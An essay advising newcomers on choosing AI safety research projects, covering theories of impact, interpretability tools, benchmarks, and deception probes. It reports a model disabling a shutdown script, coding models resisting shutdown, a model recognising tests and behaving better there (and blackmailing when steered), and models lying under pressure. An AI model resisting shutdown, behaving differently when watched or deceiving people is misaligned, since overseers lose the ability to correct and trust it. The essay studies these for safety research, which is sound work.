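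- **Finding the circuit behind a behaviour.** A circuit is the small set of model components responsible for a task. Once researchers had found one, they often had nothing further to do with it, because components such as layers and attention heads had no clear meaning of their own.
- **Small improvements to SAEs.** He included papers that picked a task merely to see how SAEs would do on it.

He made exceptions for substantially different ways of breaking down activations, and for SAEs used as one tool in a larger investigation. He also said that people doing throwaway exercises needn't worry about fads.

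Evidence from 2026 supports the exception for SAEs as tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as valuable for studying safety-related behaviour in the company's models. Researchers find a worrying transcript, see which features were active, and watch for those features in other transcripts. But a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar. Fellows at Anthropic therefore trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. When a model judged which features described a turn more fully, it chose the new ones 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74% against 95% for the old ones). The change to the SAE was fairly small, but the fellows could say whose work it was meant to make easier.

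Other researchers now question whether anyone needed SAEs to separate a model's concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. In November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap) reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

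These results weaken Nanda's case against circuits, since a researcher may learn more from a circuit made of readable neurons than from one made of whole layers, but they don't make every neuron project relevant to safety. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks and found that they detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A newcomer who uses neurons instead of SAEs still has to say what the neurons will be used for and whether a simpler method would do.

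Anthropic's interpretability team has made a shift much like DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, though it continues some basic science. A newcomer who learned the field from the team's older papers could easily miss this change.

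### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

SAE scores provide little evidence for or against safety. Other scores are described as safety scores but rise whenever models become more capable, even without safety research. In 2024, Ren and colleagues studied how common this was.

The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common sense, and calculated the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination, known as the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They then scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and measured how closely its ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of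 the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
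| Giving replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study largely rose with general capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model, then announce the result as progress on safety. A newcomer can do the same by accident, for example by applying a "truthfulness" method to a newer model and comparing it with an older, less knowledgeable model without the method.

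The study's work on calibration shows how the confusion can arise within a single score. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has 0.09 because it is right more often. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

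The Brier score can still fairly compare two calibration methods on the same model, since the model's knowledge stays much the same. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they think people stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better model is an easier way to raise the score. A newcomer can avoid this by running the old and new methods on one model and reporting whether its general ability changed.

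The correlations describe models available in 2024 and may well differ for current ones. The study also left out transparency, hidden triggers and other areas without established benchmarks, so it provides no direct evidence about SAEs. A high correlation suggests that a property will probably improve as models do, which is a reason for safety researchers to work on something else, even if the property is important.

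Ren and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that measurement should replace the verbal arguments of alignment theory as a guide to machine-learning research on safety. Their correlations can't fully replace those arguments, because someone still has to explain how the thing being measured could lead to harm. A count of how often a model uses the letter q would probably have little to do with its capability, but that would not make it a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues themselves note that a low correlation doesn't guarantee a benchmark's quality.

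Later work on WMDP, the weapons benchmark in the table, supports this. More capable models know more that could be misused, so a developer can't improve a model's WMDP score just by making it more capable. Developers have instead tried "unlearning", further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP's cybersecurity questions and found that most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A newcomer could improve on one of these methods and report a better score on a benchmark that passes the correlation test, yet leave the dangerous knowledge in the model.

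The advice to look for problems that persist or get worse as models improve has held up better. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading what the model writes, and gives people who study model internals a reason to build monitors that don't depend on written reasoning.

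### One project in two versions

Suppose a newcomer has an idea for a new penalty for training SAEs. In the first version of the project, they train SAEs with the old and new penalties on Gemma-2-2B. With 160 features active, the SAE trained with the new penalty accounts for 86% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the old one. In the paper's introduction, the newcomer writes that better SAEs make models easier to understand and therefore safer. They can finish the project in a month, but they can't say what a safety team could do at 86% that it couldn't do at 85%.

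The second version starts from a task that safety teams already have, which is finding out what a model is concealing. Researchers have released small models trained to hide a secret word. The newcomer takes ten of these and has another AI model guess each word, first from a conversation alone and then from the same conversation with a list of the active SAE features. They also try a simpler method, starting the secret-keeping model's answer with "My secret word is" and seeing how it continues. If a suitable SAE already exists, the project takes a few days.

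A secret word is a crude substitute for a dangerous plan, so the newcomer would have to repeat any success with harder secrets. But either result would change what they do next. If the SAE finds no words that the simpler methods miss, they can set it aside and look for secrets that those methods can't find. If it finds three such words, the new penalty is worth trying, and they can judge it by how many more words it helps the SAE find.

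## What a theory of impact must contain, and whether every project needs one

The newcomer may be right that the first version of the SAE project would help with safety, but doesn't mention anyone who would use the result.

### Five links

A theory of impact that other people can check has five links: a threat model, a subproblem whose solution would make that threat less likely or less serious, a result the project could produce, someone who would use the result, and what they would then do differently. The code-checking project has all five, and any of them could fail.

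| Link | In the code-checking project | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | AI agents put deliberate flaws into a company's code, and a copy of the same model lets them through. | Copies may have no tendency to cover for each other. |
| Subproblem | Find a checker that catches the flaws a copy would miss. | Agents that can already change the company's servers directly have no need to hide anything in the code. |
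| Result | Another developer's checker catches 40 of 50 planted flaws, and the copy catches 25. | The researcher wrote the flaws. Flaws that a model designed to escape notice might fool both checkers. |
| User | The engineer who chooses the company's checking software. | The company's contracts may forbid sending its code to another developer. |
| Different action | The company switches checkers. | The company was about to switch anyway, because the other checker is cheaper. |

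If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Those would be excellent odds for a research project, but they also mean that a newcomer gains little by working on a link that is already strong. Ten more pages about the threat model won't help if the engineer can't legally use the other checker, which the newcomer could find out with one email.

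Published theories of impact often leave the last two links open. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a directory of research agendas, covers the kind of work that Google DeepMind's interpretability team now does. According to its entry, researchers who apply interpretability skills to concrete problems can quickly build tools that help with tasks such as detecting hidden goals. That is enough detail for a directory, which here summarizes the work of perhaps 30 to 60 people in a sentence. A newcomer who wanted to build such a tool would still need to say who would run it and what that person would do when it found a hidden goal.

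### An early template

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Eight of the 15 questions are about how the work would make advanced AI safer. They cover the hazards it would reduce, a future disaster it might prevent, whether the findings rest on strong assumptions, and whether the method reduces performance so much that competing companies would avoid it. Six more are about whether the work could speed up AI capabilities in general, and in one of these researchers argue against their own project. The last question is for anything else.

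Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to withstand small changes to an image that are meant to fool it. They argue that a system pursuing a flawed objective will look for every gap between that objective and what people wanted, much as an attacker looks for images that fool a classifier, so objectives also need to withstand attack. They acknowledge that the paper's way of measuring small changes may not carry over to objectives. They also tick the box for competitive pressure, because adversarial training made classifiers less accurate and took more computation to train. A reader who doubts the project can use the sheet to see which steps in the argument to dispute.

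Researchers can answer all of the questions without naming a particular user. This fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's view that it is simplistic to require every project to reduce risk directly. They argue that engineers who study accidents in complex systems now look at many contributing factors instead of one root cause at the start of a chain. These factors include the cost of a safety feature, the size of the safety team and whether staff ignore alarms because there are too many. The sheet therefore has a separate question about "diffuse effects" on such factors.

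A newcomer can use that question well or badly. A monitor that costs a tenth as much to run contributes diffusely because more companies would use it, and the newcomer can check the price. "Safety culture" is much harder to check. The sheets for adversarial training and for a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally both list it as a diffuse effect. Almost anyone who calls their paper safety research could claim the same, including the newcomer who cut an image classifier's error by 0.2 percentage points.

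### When an answer would change a decision

The last two links concern a decision. A question is *decision-relevant* if different answers would lead some identifiable person or body to act differently. Decision theorists measure how much an answer matters by its *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with the answer than without it.

Suppose a lab has built a monitor to stop harmful actions by its AI agents. Relying on the monitor is worth +10 if the monitor works and −30 if it fails. The lab could instead pay people to review the agents' actions, which is worth 0 either way. A researcher offers to run a test that would show for certain whether the monitor works.

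If the lab thinks there is a 70% chance that the monitor works, relying on it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. Without the test, the lab would therefore pay for review and get 0. With the test, it has a 70% chance of learning that it can rely on the monitor and get 10, and otherwise it pays for review and gets 0. The expected value with the test is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the test is worth 7 − 0 = 7.

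If the lab is already 99% sure, relying on the monitor is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6. A perfect test would raise this to 9.9 by saving the lab from the one bad case in a hundred, so the same test is now worth only 0.3. The test is worth the most, 7.5, when the lab is 75% sure, because relying on the monitor and paying for review then look equally good.

Real tests make mistakes, which can reduce their value to nothing. A test might pass 90% of working monitors but also 20% of broken ones. If the lab is 70% confident that its monitor works, the test is still worth 4.5. If the lab is 99% confident, a failing result would lower its confidence only to about 93%, and it would still do better to rely on the monitor. Since neither result would change the decision, the test is worth zero, however carefully the researcher runs it.

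Newcomers can rarely put numbers on a real decision, but they can ask whether anyone is undecided and what result would change that person's choice. Even on a very important topic, nobody may be undecided, perhaps because the lab is sure of the answer or because commercial pressure will determine the decision. The calculation also counts only decisions that somebody can already describe, so it would give a value close to zero for a basic discovery that may inform dozens of decisions nobody faces yet.

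Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes an investigation with a clear use. The company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer, and was told that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was on the same computer, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The investigation was useful because a developer would want to respond quite differently to a model that was scheming to survive than to one that was confused. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it couldn't reconcile finishing the problems with being shut down. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's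 coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions, so conflicting instructions don't explain the behaviour of every model.

### A stepping-stone goal, a proxy task and a time limit

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is mainly about how to choose projects. The DeepMind team had found it easy to do research that made no real progress, such as its work on SAEs, and proposes three safeguards.

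One part of a theory of impact is a "North Star", a goal much smaller than safe AI but meaningful as a step towards it. Another is a *proxy task*, something researchers can measure today to check their progress towards a goal they can't measure directly. For example, a researcher might want developers to be able to judge how well aligned future models are. Their North Star could be to stop models from acting differently when tested, and their proxy task could be to suppress such a difference in one current model. Google DeepMind suggests that researchers ask whether success on the proxy task would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different proxy task.

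The third safeguard is a time limit for projects that start from curiosity. The team picks a setting where useful findings seem likely, such as troubling behaviour in a released model, and explores freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. It then looks for a proxy task that would confirm what it found. If there isn't one, the team may extend the period once but should otherwise move on.

Two MATS projects that the team supervised show the difference. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang began with the task of stopping a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. They kept this task and discarded several methods before one worked. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando began by looking at why models make things up. They had nothing to test until they came across SAE features that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts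 about the person or thing it was discussing. By strengthening these features, they could make the model invent facts or claim not to know the answers to easy questions.

Even the Google DeepMind team does not ask every project for a complete theory of impact. In a companion post, the team says that exploratory work needs only one "somewhat plausible story" for how it could help. Keeping that story in mind while exploring helps the researcher decide which findings to follow up.

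### Steering a model that knows it is being tested

The team's main example is an experiment Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, and the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations or subtracting it while the model runs. Researchers can find a suitable pattern by comparing the activations for two prompts, one that describes a scenario as fiction and one that describes it as real. When the team subtracted a pattern for awareness of being tested, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

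The first two links are strong. The threat is a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use, and the subproblem is to stop it from acting differently when tested. Anthropic was also an obvious user, because it was then deciding whether the model was safe to release.

The result is harder to interpret because subtracting the pattern might have done more than hide the test from the model. If the pattern also contained something related to good behaviour, removing it could have caused misbehaviour that would never occur in ordinary use. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says that researchers must check for it. Hua and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also both report that steering increased misaligned behaviour only some of the time. Neither 0% nor 8% is the rate in real use, which nobody has measured.

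DeepMind's post describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. But Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says that explaining the effect doesn't require assuming strategic deception, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

The experiment did not stop the release. Whichever method the investigators used to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, it still behaved about as well as earlier Claude models, and usually better. They concluded that developers need more realistic tests, and recommended that checks of a model's internals become a standard part of safety evaluation before release. A later Anthropic system card includes a section on suppressing awareness of being tested, so the experiment seems to have changed how the company audits models. The experiment was also relevant to the release, because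 a test's value depends on all the results it could have produced, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason to delay if the steered model had behaved far worse than its predecessors.

The problem persists. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

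The example fits DeepMind's scheme slightly awkwardly, because the experiment began with curiosity rather than a North Star or a proxy task. Someone on Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model then blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. DeepMind's post acknowledges this origin, and adds that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. Still, the team was working in very favourable conditions. It had early access to a new model, and even before it asked the question, it had colleagues who could use the answer in a decision they were about to make about that model.

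### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the post that asking for theories of impact steers people away from important science. He wrote that major scientific contributions often come from curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he said it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of impact for the greatest breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them.

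This is probably true of Newton and Darwin. But they are famous because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the equally curious people who found nothing. The examples show that great work can begin without a theory of impact, but not how often such work succeeds, which someone choosing a project would need to know.

Ngo then argued that requiring a theory of impact changes what people attempt. If nobody can write one for a breakthrough, a field that requires one will reject the projects that might lead to breakthroughs. Also requiring work to be useful within ten years would, he thought, create a sense of scarcity and tension that is bad for this kind of thinking. How much the field would lose depends on how strict the requirement is. Few people could fill in all five links for a new science, but telling a single somewhat plausible story is much easier, and Darwin could probably have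 told one about breeding pigeons.

Finally, Ngo thinks alignment needs science of this kind because a contribution has to be principled to be reliably good. He named interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) as about the only two areas of AI safety that meet this standard. He was unsure whether most other work, including evaluations and governance, helps or harms. He doesn't claim everyone will die without such science, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%.

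Rohin Shah, who also works at Google DeepMind, disagreed mainly with this last premise. He said that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, which each improve matters a little. Shah listed several, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and limiting the harm that an untrusted model can do, and said that any of them could determine whether a catastrophe happens. He accepted that such work might backfire, but thought the same was true of almost anything, including basic science. Ngo came to regret the word "marginalist", saying that it had conflated two things he distrusted, engineering without scientific understanding and work that mostly aims to persuade politicians.

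Their disagreement is therefore largely about how hard alignment is. If many partial measures can add up to enough safety, it makes sense to ask researchers what each project contributes. If they can't, asking this may fill the field with projects that have good answers but together achieve little.

Another commenter, apparently Wei Dai, worried about curiosity itself. The comment relies on Dai's idea of "illegible" safety problems, those that leaders and policymakers find hard to recognise, and its author mentions an early interest in cryptocurrency. The commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven most progress in AI until commercial motives took over in recent years, and so had helped create the danger that safety researchers now study. The commenter worried that a curious researcher could unintentionally add to this danger, for instance by solving a well-known problem that was holding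 back a system's release while a less visible one remained. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field abandoned this aim when it began to pursue measurable scores. He conceded that it is easy to fit such a story to the past.

This concern supports requiring researchers to say how a project might do harm, which is a much weaker requirement than a theory of impact. Researchers can usually meet it even when they can't say how the project will help. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for this when they have researchers argue against their own work.

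Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a case similar to Ngo's with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo's telescope impressed the Venetian Senate because it revealed distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had long wondered whether the Earth went round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay to say that some questions are more important than others. Galileo had a great question, a new instrument that could help answer it and an experiment he could do that night. He had no theory of impact, but he would have passed the test of having a tractable first step.

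The DeepMind team had anticipated much of this. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, and they accept that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights. But they expect too many researchers to choose it, because many enjoy it most, though they offer no count to support this.

### Proxy tasks and understanding

Yogesh raised a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). Researchers can judge interpretability work by whether it taught them something real about a model, or by whether it improved a measure such as the rate of deception. Yogesh expects the second standard to replace the first. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but under DeepMind's scheme the result is compared with simpler methods that don't look inside. The projects that survive will be those that improved the measure, whether or not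 they taught researchers anything about the model.

Yogesh's example is a recent technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but researchers can't tell which part of the activations led to which part of a description, and a description may include thoughts the other model never had. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding a model or to improving a measure.

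But a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one task the DeepMind team recommends, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it. A researcher can also predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving people, and then try it. Someone who passes tests like these has probably learned something about the model. Such tests resolve the objection for a single well-designed project, but not for a field in which other tasks are easier to set up and publish.

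The tasks can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which would score very well on a poor test but miss any real deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the scheme, makes this its main warning, because the harder researchers work to improve a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from the goal.

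Researchers who want full understanding can offer a theory of impact too. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* a few days after DeepMind's post. Gao argues that a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of applying it to very different future systems, or at least of getting a warning before it fails. Someone who fixed a problem by trial and error does not know when it will return. Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress in this work, for example by deleting everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the model still performs its task. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to use weaker measures for now.

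Gao's argument includes a threat, a result and a use, so a project can be ambitious, slow and driven by curiosity and still have a theory of impact. That leaves fewer projects that need an exemption. The most doubtful part of the argument is whether anyone can produce the result. One commenter thought that no human could fully understand something as detailed as a large model.

### Newcomers and their own curiosity

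Newcomers have few past hunches to check, so their strong feeling that a question is interesting is less informative than an experienced researcher's would be. Google DeepMind says that exploratory work is often harder than focused work and takes more research taste. It often recommends that people at an early stage compromise by choosing a provisional proxy task, exploring for a few days and then deciding whether to change it. It suggests a more focused project if several rounds of exploration produce nothing they can confirm.

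Some newcomers have done well without a task. Christina Lu led a MATS project under Lindsey that started with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The team spent a month or two trying things before it found a pattern in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and it could then ask whether strengthening this pattern made a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's post suggests that a proxy task at the start might have prevented the discovery. It also attributes the success of Lindsey's team to excellent taste and early access to new models, and says few of its readers are likely to have these advantages. Because Lu had a mentor with both, she took a much smaller risk than a newcomer who spends two months exploring alone.

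Part of Ngo's objection is a fear that the next generation will give up on fundamental progress before they know what they are giving up. A newcomer who only takes on projects with a named user may never find out whether they are good at projects without one. Spending two weeks of a twelve-week fellowship on exploration seems a reasonable way to find out. Two weeks may be too short for theoretical work, and the DeepMind team agrees that the limit should be longer where results come slowly.

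How much of a theory of impact a newcomer needs therefore depends on what they are doing. A practice exercise needs none. A short exploration needs one plausible story, some thought about possible harm and a date to reconsider the project, preferably with somebody outside it. A project that will take months and that the newcomer will present as a contribution to safety needs all five links, though some can be guesses if they are labelled as such. "I don't yet know who would use this" is a good entry in a first draft, since a mentor can then see where to help.

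The date for reconsidering the project is also a kind of test, so the monitor example applies to it. The review could save the newcomer months if they would drop the project after two weeks without a promising result, but it is useless if they have already decided to continue regardless.

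## Finding a first step without losing the hard problem

A review after two weeks is of little use if the project can't produce anything for two months. The newcomer needs a *well-scoped project*, with a stated question, a method within reach, a time limit and a result that would count as an answer. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists checks that danesherbs (Dane Sherburn) came to use as a MATS fellow. They include whether he could explain the question in a few sentences, whether he would get any feedback in the first week, and how easily he could leave the project if it wasn't working out.

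Many narrow machine-learning projects pass these checks, but it is harder to find one that also addresses the problem that brought the newcomer to the field.

### From detecting deception to a two-week experiment

Suppose a newcomer wants to detect deception in AI systems. That problem is too broad to start on directly, but narrowing it in four steps reduces it to about two weeks' work. Each step leaves out part of the original problem, so the newcomer needs some early sign that the smaller question is still worth asking.

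| Narrower aim | What the newcomer gives up | Result that would justify going on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something | Flattery and other misleading habits with no plan behind them | The model drops its false story when it learns that the listener knows the truth |
| Detect lies, meaning statements that the model itself believes are false | Deception by means of true statements, and the model's reasons for lying | The model reliably gives the right answer when it has no reason to lie |
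| Detect lies with a linear probe in one small open model | Larger models, and methods that don't look inside a model | A probe trained on some of these lies picks out the rest |
| Train the probe on lies told to order, and test it on lies told under pressure | Role-play, deliberate underperformance on tests, and many other settings | The probe catches lies that another model misses when it reads only the text |

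Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue for concentrating on strategic deception. Developers can measure flattery in a model's behaviour and train against it, but a model that deceives strategically might try to defeat the measurement. However, researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic. Smith and his co-authors compare this to interpreting a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second, simpler explanation looks better. A researcher can test a model similarly by changing what the listener knows.

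Studying lies avoids the question of motive, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes. A prompt can sometimes change a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere both times. Smith and colleagues think switching to studying lies helps but runs into much the same difficulties.

After all four cuts, the newcomer is asking whether a probe trained on lies a model was instructed to tell also catches lies told under pressure. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), a team from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, tested something close to this. They gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. Using about 200 facts, they trained a probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction it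 had received. They then tried the probe on ten sets of more realistic deception.

The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same set.

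A newcomer could spend a week repeating this on a newer model, with perhaps a hundred pressured lies and a hundred honest answers. They could spend a second week comparing the results with those from two other detectors. One would be a probe trained on some of the pressured lies, to see how well any probe of this type could do. The other would be a language model that reads only the text.

If the probe trained on pressured lies does well and the original doesn't, the activations contain the information and the newcomer needs better training examples. This is the most likely outcome, because when Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe directly on each of the ten sets, nine of the probes scored at least 0.993. If both probes fail, it is worth spending a day on another layer before giving up on probes for this kind of lie. If the original probe works but catches nothing that the text reader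 misses, the newcomer should look for lies that leave no trace in the text. If it does catch extra lies, they have a reason to undo the last cut and try the probe on lies that a model tells for its own reasons during a long task.

A high probe score can be misleading. For *Rift* (2026), researchers took 12 facts in each of three subjects and trained a probe on lies about one subject. It detected lies about the other two perfectly, but it may have learned the template of the lies instead of anything about deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this suspicion. Four of its five probes scored above 0.95 on an unfamiliar set where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers had identical wording and only the instructions differed. On a role-play set where the answers differed, no probe scored above 0.706. In *The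 Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), two probes were both perfect on new examples of a familiar kind, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials of another kind.

Narrowing the project to one kind of lie gives up a good deal, because detecting one kind is little evidence that a probe will detect another. But Natarajan and colleagues concluded that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it fears and train a probe for that. When they looked for a single probe to use on every dataset, the average score rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, which is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the results. A newcomer may therefore have a more useful project if they target a particular kind of lie instead of trying to detect every kind.

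Newcomers can easily lose sight of their original aim as they narrow a problem. AI Safety Camp provided the computing power for *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), another study of how deception probes handle unfamiliar cases. Its impact statement uses a machine-learning conference's stock wording, which gives the goal as advancing machine learning and mentions no particular consequence. A newcomer who kept a record of each time they narrowed the problem could use that record in the impact statement instead.

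### Testing the likeliest failure first

Most projects have several parts that must all succeed, and people tend to begin with the part they know how to do. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) describes doing this himself, then having to scrap the whole plan when he reached the hard part. He recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

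Suppose part A of a project is to write and check several thousand scenarios in which a model might lie. It takes 4 weeks and has a 90% chance of success. Part B is to get a probe to detect the lies, which takes 1 week and has a 30% chance. The newcomer stops as soon as either part fails.

If they start with A, they will spend 4 weeks on it and have a 90% chance of spending another week on B, so the expected time is 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks. If they start with B, the expected time is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 weeks. The project has the same 27% chance of success in either order (0.9 × 0.3). But with A first, there is a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) that they will build the whole set of scenarios and only then discover that the probe doesn't work.

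The newcomer can find the better order by dividing each part's chance of failure by the time it takes, then starting with the highest figure. Part A has 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025 and part B has 0.7 ÷ 1 = 0.7. The hardest part doesn't always come first, because a quick task with a modest chance of failure can rank above a slow one with a high chance. Steinhardt compares a 30-minute task that has a 90% chance of success with a 4-hour task that has a 40% chance. The short task should go first if failures show up only at the end. If a failure can show up at any moment, the long task ranks slightly higher. He admits that nobody can estimate such probabilities well, so close calls like this one aren't worth much thought, but the gap between A and B is large.

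B seems to depend on A, since a probe needs lies to detect. Steinhardt recommends trying to "de-risk" each part by looking for a quick way to learn whether it is feasible before doing it properly. Fifty rough scenarios might show that the probe is hopeless. He also recommends measuring a ceiling (the best performance anyone could hope for) and a baseline from a simple method. In the deception experiment, the probe trained on pressured lies provides the ceiling and the text reader provides the baseline.

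When something fails, Steinhardt asks why. One version of a general approach is perhaps a thousandth of the possible versions, so its failure is weak evidence against the approach unless the cause would affect the other versions too. He reports that he made little progress for more than a year before adopting these habits and then finished a project about every four months, though he also credits other changes.

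In alignment, the rule can delay the part of a project that matters most. The deception project is most likely to fail because a probe that catches today's models lying won't catch a much more capable model that is trying to hide its lies. Suppose there is a 90% chance of this, and finding out would take ten years. That part scores 0.9 ÷ 520 weeks, or about 0.002, so it comes after even the slow and fairly safe work of writing scenarios. This order makes sense for someone who will eventually do every part. But a newcomer with a twelve-week fellowship may never reach the most important part, and if everybody follows the rule, the field may not reach it either.

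### Short projects with borrowed ideas

Beginners are especially bad at estimating how likely a project is to fail. Nanda's advice for newcomers to interpretability gets around this by keeping early projects so short that a bad choice wastes little time. The newcomer spends at most a month on the basics, then does throwaway projects of one to five days, and then moves on to sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, the newcomer reviews what happened and switches to a different project unless the current one is going very well, in which case it can grow into a longer project.

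Nanda bases this order on how quickly people get feedback on each skill. They can find out within minutes whether their code runs, and within hours what an experiment shows. It takes weeks to learn whether they were right to abandon a direction, and months to learn whether an idea was good. Someone who starts by trying to think of a great project is therefore practising the skill that gets the least feedback.

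He tells beginners to "cheat" by borrowing an idea from a mentor or extending a published paper. For example, he suggests taking an earlier paper's probes for true and false statements, rebuilding them for a more modern model, and trying to break them. That project is close to the deception experiment, and a newcomer could begin it without working out any of the four cuts first.

Nanda also warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they can tell when an idea is bad. He doesn't think they should avoid this entirely, since chasing an exciting idea and finding out it was wrong can be a good lesson. Much less time is lost if the project lasts five days rather than five months.

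A borrowed idea may be out of date, as many SAE projects were. The schedule suits interpretability, where many experiments take minutes, better than mathematics, where a newcomer might need a week to understand the question. A person who changes topic every two weeks can easily do ten convenient but unrelated projects. They could guard against this by also asking at each review which of the earlier cuts the next sprint would undo.

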